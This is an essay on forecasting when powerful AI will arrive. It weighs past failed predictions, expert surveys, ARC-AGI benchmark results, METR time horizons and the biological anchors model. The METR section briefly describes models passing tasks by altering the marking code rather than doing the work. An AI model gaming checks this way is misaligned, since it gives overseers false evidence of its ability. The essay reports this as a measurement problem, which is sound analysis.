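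The date fell from 2047 to 2042 between two AI Impacts surveys, and it may fall again in the next, perhaps to 2037, especially since the 2024 respondents had not seen the models of 2025 and 2026. However, a forecaster who expects to be persuaded of an earlier date should adopt it now, and the Metaculus medians show that forecasts can move later during a year of rapid technical progress. Even 2042 falls outside the ten-year limit for short timelines, so anyone who uses the AI Impacts surveys to support short timelines must also argue that the researchers are still too cautious.

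## Forecasts that powerful AI would arrive soon

Sceptics can also point to failed predictions that powerful AI would arrive soon, which date back to the 1950s, when AI was barely a field of research. If missed predictions count against people who said that AI could not do something, they must also count against people who said that it would soon do nearly everything.

### The chess champion

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, gave a lecture that he had written with the computer scientist Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. Simon and Newell expected four things within ten years:

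- A digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

They added that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does, but gave no date. The chess prediction seemed relevant to this broader one because many early researchers thought that understanding great chess would mean understanding intelligence in general.

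The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared the predictions with the results so far. The chess program that Newell and Simon had written with a colleague had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. A computer was supposed to be champion within two more years, but Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." A leading researcher had claimed that another program found a geometry proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the theorem was an elementary one about isosceles triangles and that the proof dated from about 300 AD. The program's designer had written in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, a deadline that had passed by 1965.

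In 1967 Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) recounts with relish that a newsletter printed the moves with Dreyfus's own line about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction.

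The wording supports him. Later retellings have exaggerated his claim, as with some of Marcus's claims about language models. For example, according to CASTAC, a blog by anthropologists of technology, Dreyfus believed that a computer could not beat even a child. Beating Dreyfus was also no great achievement for the machine. Greenblatt later said that Dreyfus wasn't a particularly good player, and *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur.

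But Dreyfus had also claimed that digital computers had limits. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that significant progress in two of them, including the one containing chess, would need "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing example. Papert objected that Dreyfus was drawing conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do.

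Papert was right about chess. *Thinking Machines*, Distillations' history of AI, opens with the game on 11 May 1997 in which the world champion Garry Kasparov lost his match to IBM's Deep Blue. Deep Blue was a digital computer, and much of its strength came from examining enormous numbers of possible moves.

Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess was out of date within two years, but Simon and Newell's date for a machine champion was 30 years too early. Someone who watched Dreyfus lose in 1967 and concluded that Simon and Newell had been right would have made a serious mistake by relying on the argument from failed predictions, which treats a critic's error about what machines could do as evidence for a believer's date. This one case doesn't show that the argument always fails.

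### How common was the early hype?

In a review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) found one main period of hype about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. He read several histories of the field and tracked down the original sources of many predictions to examine the common claim that AI researchers have promised human-level machines every decade since the 1950s.

Some early predictions were as bold as their reputation. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion in scientific progress in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far cleverer than any human to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

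Muehlhauser thinks that people exaggerate two of the most famous examples. The first is Simon's claim in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. This argument is only partly convincing, because comparative advantage concerns what each party does relatively best, and people could keep one even if machines were better at everything. Simon could therefore have expected this and still meant that machines would be able to do any human work.

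The other example is weaker. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the Moon by itself for months.

The famous optimists were not typical either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level computing systems within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take longer. The 50 years ended in 2022, before GPT-4 was released, so well over half of the respondents were too early, though the largest group was right.

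Sceptics inside the field also had reasons that look good today. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested at a 1961 event that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a machine in which groups of components, rather than single ones, performed each function. Modern neural networks work somewhat like this, although they run on digital computers. Shannon expected little from the neural networks of his time for a decade or two. At the same event, Minsky offered bets about what computers would eventually be able to read, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait.

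Muehlhauser found that after 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the next few decades. A second boom came in the early 1980s, but it was mostly about "expert systems", programs that captured a specialist's knowledge of some narrow task. The phrase "AI winter" comes from AI researchers, who used it in 1984 to warn each other about inflated expectations.

This weakens the usual argument from past hype. If researchers had promised human-level AI every decade and failed each time, we would have a strong reason to discount their current promises. One large failure in the field's first two decades is a weaker reason, although it involved some of the people who knew most about AI.

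Muehlhauser thinks he might well have believed the hype himself if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, though he admits that this is hard to know in hindsight. He had expected Dreyfus's 1965 paper to be poor, but concluded that its criticism of the methods of the time was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He notes that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with those methods. Dreyfus could therefore be a good critic of 1960s AI and still be wrong about what digital computers would eventually do.

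### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

People have long joked that human-level AI is always 20 years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this against 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, which researchers for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, for instance by taking the middle of a range.

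The predictions fit the joke fairly well. Of 62 predictions that the paper attributed to experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 that it attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The predictions were a poor fit for a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Of 55 predictors whose life expectancy Armstrong and Sotala could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death.

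Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, again judged expert timelines to be unreliable. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that the earlier comparison with non-experts rested on a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. They had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's trust in experts. As a result, several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

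Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by who had made them:

| Group | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The data are sparse, but people who had chosen to work on general AI clearly differed from other AI researchers, and were twice as likely to predict that it was 10 to 25 years away. They may have known more about the subject, or they may have chosen it because they were already optimistic.

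AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the collection with duplicates removed and some other entries removed or added, leaving 65 predictions. The six from before 1980 all put AI less than the typical 30 years away, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. This supports Muehlhauser's finding that the early optimism was unusual. Predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far away. This is weak evidence that the predicted arrival of AI keeps receding, because most of the predictions were made within 20 years of each other, so the distance had little time to change.

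Even the cleaned collection is not a representative sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and the subjects of one interview series. AI Impacts found that people who volunteered a prediction in public gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people did in surveys, probably because people with exciting views are more eager to announce them.

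One of Armstrong and Sotala's findings still holds after the correction. The predictions often differ by 50 years or more, so many of them must be badly wrong, whoever made them. Forecasters of human-level AI also get almost no feedback, and expert judgment tends to be poor without it. They will soon get some, because the median predicted date in the collection is 2030 and about half of the predictions will have come due by then.

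In a 2022 review of well-known futurists, Dan Luu found that few of the predictions he could check had come true. He blamed this partly on futurists assuming that fast trends would continue and knowing too little about the fields they discussed. But the predictions ranged from transport to medicine, so they are only indirect evidence about how well AI researchers forecast AI.

### Hinton on radiologists

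Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added it might take ten. People usually repeat the prediction in a stronger form. For example, Townhall (2026), a conservative American opinion site, wrote that Hinton had predicted the profession would no longer exist after five years.

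Radiology still exists as a profession, and Townhall cites a projection that it will grow by about 26% over the coming decades. In a June 2026 interview that Townhall quotes, Hinton called his prediction "way early" and gave two reasons for the mistake. AI helps radiologists read scans faster and more cheaply, but hospitals have responded by doing more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and only interpreted scans, whereas most radiologists do much more.

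Hinton's advice combined a date claim about reading scans with an effect claim about jobs. The effect claim was plainly wrong, but the date claim is harder to grade. Hinton says that regulators have approved around a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans, but approval doesn't show that a system is better than a radiologist across the range of cases a hospital sees. Both of his reasons would apply even if AI now read every kind of scan perfectly. This matters for forecasts of transformative AI, which also have to infer a machine's effect on the world from its ability.

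### Musk on AGI and Amodei on code

In April 2024 Elon Musk said in an interview on X that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the following year, or within two years. Those deadlines passed at the end of 2025 and in April 2026. Some researchers in the Cybernews poll said that AGI already exists, but Musk set a much higher standard than the poll did, and no system has clearly met it. He had earlier suggested 2029, so he had moved his forecast to an earlier date before it failed.

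Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a more specific forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in March 2025. He said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not say whose code he meant, but he was wrong about the world's software as a whole. Keenable's list *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) gives later public estimates that AI wrote around 25% to 30% of code at major companies.

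Amodei's forecast should have been easiest to meet at Anthropic itself, which builds one of the leading coding models and has good reason to use it. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company reported that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code it merged, or accepted into its software, in May 2026. That figure doesn't show that the share had reached 90%, even eight months after Amodei's deadline. It is also the company's own count, and it doesn't measure how much more work gets done.

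Still, before February 2025 AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code. Someone who had responded to Amodei by predicting that AI would write 20% of the company's code in May 2026 would have been much further off than he was. His forecast failed because its deadline was too early, but the change he described mostly happened at Anthropic within 14 months.

Both men run AI companies that gain from excitement about fast progress. Their public forecasts may not match the dates they would bet on, so their record is a poor measure of how well people with short timelines forecast in general.

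### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has written two scenarios detailed enough to check. He posted the first, *What 2026 Looks Like*, on LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It describes AI developments year by year but gives no probabilities for most events, so it is hard to score exactly.

Much of Kokotajlo's story was right in outline. He expected chatbots to become popular, companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model, and the public to become intensely excited. He expected AI assistants to become important in 2026. He was too cautious about Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. He expected AI to match human experts at it in 2025, but in 2022 Meta announced a program that played at a strong human level. His worst misses were about society. He thought AI-driven propaganda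 and censorship would split the internet into separate ideological territories, and nothing so drastic has happened.

This forecast is better than most in this section, and it came from someone who expected powerful AI soon. But it is a single success, and people remember it because it turned out well, while other scenarios written in 2021 are largely forgotten.

The second scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote it with Scott Alexander and three others for the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, an AI company builds a system in early 2027 that programs better than the best human engineers. Such systems then speed up AI research so much that machines far surpass people by the end of the year. The scenario was not a firm prediction, and Kokotajlo's median date at publication was 2028.

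The authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to closer to 75%. If progress continued at 65% of that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive in early 2028, or in late 2027 at 75%.

This is a fairly small error for a scenario that many readers thought absurd, and it is in the same direction as those of Simon, Musk and Amodei. But the authors graded their own forecasts, and so far they have only been able to grade the easier ones, for 2025, which mostly continued existing trends. The scenario's most important claim is that AI will greatly speed up AI research, which would make progress much faster than any constant percentage of the early pace suggests. If that claim is wrong, the later events could happen many years later than forecast, even though the forecasts for 2025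 were nearly right.

### Right about the direction, wrong about the speed?

Some sceptics use this record to argue that AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely. They say that if experts were wrong about radiologists, driverless cars and code, we should distrust their predictions of something much larger. In one version of the argument, the chance of AGI within seven years is well below 0.1%.

The record justifies some distrust of new forecasts, but it can't support a probability below 0.1%. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of success after a run of failures by adding 2 to the number of failures and dividing 1 by the result. For the 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, that gives 1 in 17, or about 6%. Even this gives the record too much weight, because the failures were not independent. If human-level AI had not arrived by 2000, every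 prediction of an earlier date failed for that same reason. Sceptics who give a figure below 0.1% must therefore rely almost entirely on other arguments, such as the claim that language models cannot cope with new kinds of problem.

The usual reply is that the optimists were right about the direction of AI progress and wrong only about its speed. Keenable takes this view of the 29 missed deadlines it lists, noting that AI did progress and that the recent errors were mostly in confidence, scope and short deadlines. Any list of missed deadlines will consist mostly of optimists' forecasts, but this view fits Amodei and *AI 2027* well.

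Simon defended himself similarly. In 1998, the year after Deep Blue's victory, the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed him to ask for the source of the chess prediction. Simon replied that he regarded the 1957 predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again in the same position (Rapaport and Simon 1998).

Simon was right that a computer would become chess champion, which is a reasonable answer to anyone who said one never would. But it does little to defend a timeline, because a timeline is a claim about speed, and Simon allowed ten years for something that took about forty. A government that had planned for thinking machines by 1967 would have gained little from the prediction eventually coming true.

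If *AI 2027* is as wrong about its superhuman programmer as Simon was about chess, the wait will be four times as long as the scenario says. The scenario allowed 23 months from April 2025, so the programmer would instead arrive in December 2032. The error could be larger or smaller than that, and a superhuman programmer is not yet transformative AI. But a sceptic who thinks a superhuman programmer is decades away has to assume a larger error than the one in Simon's forecast, the most famous failed forecast in the field, or give a separate reason to think that the remaining problems are much harder than chess was.

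## Benchmark scores and trend lines as evidence of general ability

Forecasts of powerful AI, including *AI 2027*, rely heavily on benchmark scores. Researchers publish new scores every few weeks, whereas economic statistics come out slowly and reflect many factors besides AI.

A benchmark score directly measures how well a system does on one set of tasks. It is evidence of general ability only if those tasks require general ability, and people have often been wrong about which tasks do, as they were about chess. Forecasting AGI from a trend line also requires assuming that scores will keep rising at the same pace until they reach a level that corresponds to AGI.

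### What the ARC-AGI puzzles demand

The AI researcher François Chollet designed a series of benchmarks to deal with this problem. In 2019 he argued that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills, so a good test should consist of problems the test-taker has never practised. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the three versions so far. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the series.

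A puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or schooling, only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. Every puzzle is different, so memorising old answers should not help.

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but combines several rules. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games that the player has never seen, without instructions or a stated goal, so the player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning.

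The scores below come from the foundation's own results, including *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). Testing conditions varied, so small differences between scores mean little.

| Version | Typical human time | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 30 seconds a puzzle | About 20% (2020) | 55.5% (December 2024), 97.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 5 minutes a puzzle | 3.0% (May 2025) | 24% (winner of the 2025 contest, a small model) |
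| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | A few minutes for most games | 0.50% (March 2026) | 30.2% (July 2026), 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

The early scores are low partly because the benchmark's designers look for tasks that current systems fail. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". How long a version stays hard is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for about five years, and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months.

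ARC-AGI-3's scoring also makes weak performance look weaker. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. An AI that finishes a level in twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, so a score of 0.50% does not mean that a model won one game in 200.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that a typical person would.

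### How Chollet's claims changed

Chollet was once one of the harshest critics of language models. In a 2024 podcast interview, he called them a dead end on the path to AGI and said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" because it had drawn money away from other approaches. Afifi-Sabet repeats the claim in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* without mentioning how much scores on Chollet's own benchmark have changed since then.

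At the end of 2024, the foundation reported that ARC-AGI-1 was still undefeated and wrote that "New ideas are still needed to build AGI." But OpenAI had by then begun training language models to work through a problem at length before answering. The foundation now credits this change with giving language models their first real ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and names OpenAI's o1 and o3 as the first models to demonstrate it.

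Chollet later narrowed his criticism, writing in the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text. This narrower claim has held up better, since models with only pretraining still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

Chollet was right that pretraining alone was not enough, but the company he had accused of holding the field back soon supplied the missing idea. The new systems were still language models. Anyone who had based a timeline on his 2024 view would have expected a long detour that did not happen.

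The ARC-AGI-3 paper added the claim that reasoning models can automate work in a field only if they already know enough about it and their answers can be checked exactly. Human reasoning does not depend on prior knowledge of the field in this way. The foundation gave the models' limited ability to enter new fields as a key reason why they fell short of AGI, and it had built ARC-AGI-3 to test how well they coped with unfamiliar situations.

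But Chollet did not expect the games to stay hard for long. In a discussion under a Hacker News comment by intenex, a reader quotes a February 2026 post in which Chollet expected models to saturate the benchmark in "about one year", and scores to rise fast if the big laboratories targeted it.

### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

Models took about half that time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September 2026 that the new model scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

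The standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between moves it passes on only the notes the model writes. The other harness, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record of the game when it becomes too long.

The choice of harness was already disputed. At launch, the foundation had said that its official scores would use no harness, because a real AGI would not need task-specific help. OpenAI replied in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense the record. The foundation now publishes results for both harnesses.

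Newspapers and websites then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did the same. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, because it lets the model keep its reasoning between moves, as the human players could. The adapter is also a general feature of OpenAI's product and contains no hints about these games, unlike the hand-built harnesses that the foundation had warned about. One of those raised Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

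With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had guessed that AI would need substantially more exploration than people, even when it could finish a game. That guess proved wrong within six months, even though ARC Prize knew the benchmark better than anyone.

Astra cost much more per game than the human players did. Its best run cost about $18,800 for 55 private games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

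A more serious doubt is whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. The foundation believes that similar training, accidental or deliberate, affected results on the first two versions of the benchmark. A company can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and learn from the correct ones. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes such training harder, but a company could still make many games with the same controls and train a model on them. If Astra did well because of such practice, its score is weaker evidence of how it would handle something really new.

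ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's games are small, follow fixed rules and have a definite way to win, unlike most real-life situations.

### Have sceptics moved the goalposts?

Enthusiasts complain that whenever a machine passes a test, sceptics say the test was never a good measure of intelligence and propose a harder one. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes this complaint about Gary Marcus. He had helped to write a definition of AGI, but after Astra's release he pointed to the ten tasks in his wager with Miles Brundage, some of which look more like tests of superhuman ability than of AGI.

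The wager predates Astra by well over a year, so Marcus did not invent the tasks to avoid conceding defeat. But Forrester has a point about their difficulty. Hardly any human could make a Nobel-calibre discovery or write a Pulitzer-calibre book, so a machine's failure to do so is no evidence that it falls short of ordinary human intelligence.

In *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) grants that the complaint about shifting goalposts is often fair, but defends some shifting. He writes that if somebody had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. Because it could not, he concludes that his old idea of what such work requires was wrong, and that he would be foolish to keep using it as a test.

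There is a sound argument for dropping a test of general ability when a system passes it but plainly lacks that ability. The test rests on a guess that only a system with general ability could pass it, and the result shows that the guess was false. Keeping the original test would mean calling Deep Blue generally intelligent because someone in 1960 thought only a generally intelligent system could be a chess champion.

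But the argument also weakens the sceptic's case in a way that Patel's example does not show. Someone whose last few guesses about what requires general intelligence were wrong should be less confident in the next one. A sceptic who says in 2026 that this time the remaining tasks really do need a different kind of machine is using a method with a poor record.

The defence is also empty if the sceptic would explain away any result. A fair check is to ask what he said in advance would change his mind, and whether it did. The sceptics differ a good deal on this test.

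Chollet deserves credit for revising his forecast in line with what he had said before the results. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that when ARC-AGI-3 came out, he said any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra's results, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier. He did not accept that AGI had arrived, but the foundation that released the test had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove it.

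Patel argues that if models matched human knowledge workers, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on them, so a rise in spending to that level would count against his view. This is a demanding test, because firms might be slow to adopt a system that could already do the work.

Marcus's view is harder to classify. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance, but not proof of AGI. He expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". That prediction is almost certain to come true, since any system will have some problems, and it would be more useful if it included a number. His ten tasks are much more useful because they have a deadline. As far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of them.

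Marcus also found Astra "*extraordinarily* vindicating". While playing, Astra wrote compact notes in a kind of algebra, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world built from symbols. Astra's notes support that argument, but they count against his other claim, that systems like GPT lack such models and developers should invest in different approaches. If failures show that language models have no model of the world, and successes show that Marcus was right to demand one, no result could count against him. He does say it is an open question whether Astra can do this reliably outside these games, and answering it would help.

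Yann LeCun has changed his position least. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. Nobody can check that claim as stated until human-level intelligence is reached by some other route.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. That seems right, but it shouldn't be a reason to ignore every test. Someone who agrees with Walsh can still list several tests and say how many a system would have to pass to count as AGI.

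The next ARC-AGI benchmark may make the dispute worse. The foundation is considering how to test whether an AI can improve itself or produce open-ended innovations. Ordinary people could solve its earlier puzzles in minutes, so a machine's failure revealed a gap between it and them. Most people would also fail a test of open-ended innovation, so a machine's failure would not reveal that gap.

Enthusiasts, too, should have to make claims that evidence could refute. Jensen Huang announced in September that "AGI has arrived" but, as Forrester points out, he did not define AGI, so no observation could refute his claim.

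### How METR measures time horizons

Test scores are awkward for forecasting because they have a ceiling. Once models reach 100%, their scores can't reflect any further improvement. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring the length of the tasks that models can do, which has no upper limit in principle.

METR pays skilled people to do a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task several times. Models usually succeed on tasks that take people a minute and fail on tasks that take weeks, so METR fits a smooth curve to the success rate against task length. The model's horizon is the task length at which this curve falls to 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes people two hours, and it will fail at about half of such tasks.

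Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but estimates of the pace differ. METR's original analysis found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's January 2026 table, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Later estimates are longer. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using the horizon for 80% success, and the AI Futures Project and Anthropic also give about four months.

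The table below shows how these differences affect the date when the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or about one working year. It starts from a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, when METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so reaching 2,000 hours takes seven doublings.

| Doubling time | Horizon of one working year |
|---|---|
| 7 months | April 2030 |
| 4 months | July 2028 |
| 89 days | Late 2027 |

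Even the slowest of these trends reaches that level well before 2036. Extrapolating trends also matched or beat most individual forecasters in past tournaments, so sceptics need a reason to expect this one to slow. This is probably the strongest benchmark evidence for short timelines.

There are good reasons to read the table cautiously, though. Succeeding in half of all attempts is a low standard for work that nobody checks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which the horizon for 80% success is about four times shorter. Closing that gap would take two more doublings, adding six to fourteen months to the dates in the table. The horizon for near-perfect reliability is much shorter still, and much more uncertain. The tasks also come mostly from software and research engineering, where developers can easily check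 a model's answers and train it on them, so progress may be slower in other kinds of work.

The newest models are also difficult to measure. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails, and its current collection has too few very long ones. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond the data, and small changes in the results can move the estimate a long way. METR therefore gives the horizon of Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours" and considers values above 16 hours unreliable. So nobody can use this measure to tell whether progress sped up or slowed down over the summer of 2026.

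Cheating causes another problem. A model may satisfy the program that marks a task without doing the task, for instance by altering the marking code. For example, a model might make ten attempts at day-long tasks, succeed honestly in four, cheat in three and fail in three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, and its horizon is less than a day. If METR excludes the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is four out of seven, or 57%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. METR had to choose between scoring rules like these for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It gave three values and said the figures were not robust.

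None of these rules is obviously right. A model that cheats may have been unable to do the task, or may have found an easier way to pass. An employer would care about the honest successes, while someone worried about dangerous AI might find the cheating more alarming than an honest failure.

Errors like this have a limited effect on dates because growth is exponential. If the true horizon is half the published one, every date in the table moves later by one doubling time, which is three to seven months. An error in the growth rate matters much more, because its effect on the dates increases with every doubling.

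### The biological anchors forecast

The best-known forecast of the early 2020s misjudged the pace. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to predict when transformative AI would arrive from the amount of computation developers use to train models. Scott Alexander reviews the record of her method, which became known as "biological anchors", in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

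Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI. Nobody knew, so she took a weighted average of several guesses from biology. One started from the computing capacity of the human brain. Another added up the calculations in all animal brains over the whole of evolution, which came to about 10⁴⁵ arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 had taken about 10²³. She then estimated how quickly developers would reach the required amount, and her central date fell in the 2050s.

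The speed of that approach depends on the growth in "effective compute", which is the product of three rates. Companies spend more on training each year, each dollar buys more computation, and researchers find methods that produce a better model from the same computation.

Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in prices fairly well, and so anticipated the enormous data centres of the following years. But she underestimated the gains from better methods. She expected them to add about 30% a year to what developers could do with a given amount of computation, whereas Epoch AI later estimated about 200%, or a tripling every year.

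| Yearly growth | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of training methods | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Total effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Compounded over five years, growth of 3.6 times a year comes to about 600-fold, while growth of 10.7 times a year comes to about 140,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the misjudged efficiency accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall, and faster growth in computation accounts for the rest.

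Cotra relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't aim at it directly as they can at a narrow task. Later work showed that methods improve much faster on difficult tasks at the frontier than on tasks that are already easy, and even 68% would have been far too low.

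She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any of the other three main parts. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned this warning in a critique at the time, although his main objection was about something else. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, later argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such uncertain rates. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those now common.

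In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. John Crox then put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. Alexander concludes that the original got almost everything right except the growth rates, and that one bad estimate ruined it.

The case supports the view that people underestimated AI progress. Cotra took powerful AI seriously, worked carefully, and still expected too little. An input to her forecast has failed, but events have not yet refuted the date she gave. Alexander calls the 2050s implausible mainly because most informed people now expect a different date, and they may be wrong.

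The corrected date of 2030 is also uncertain, because it still relies on biological guesses about how much computation is enough, which nobody can test until a transformative system exists. It also assumes that effective compute will keep growing about tenfold a year, although companies may run short of money, chips or electricity. Correcting the growth rates moved the model's date by 13 years, so slower growth could make it later again.

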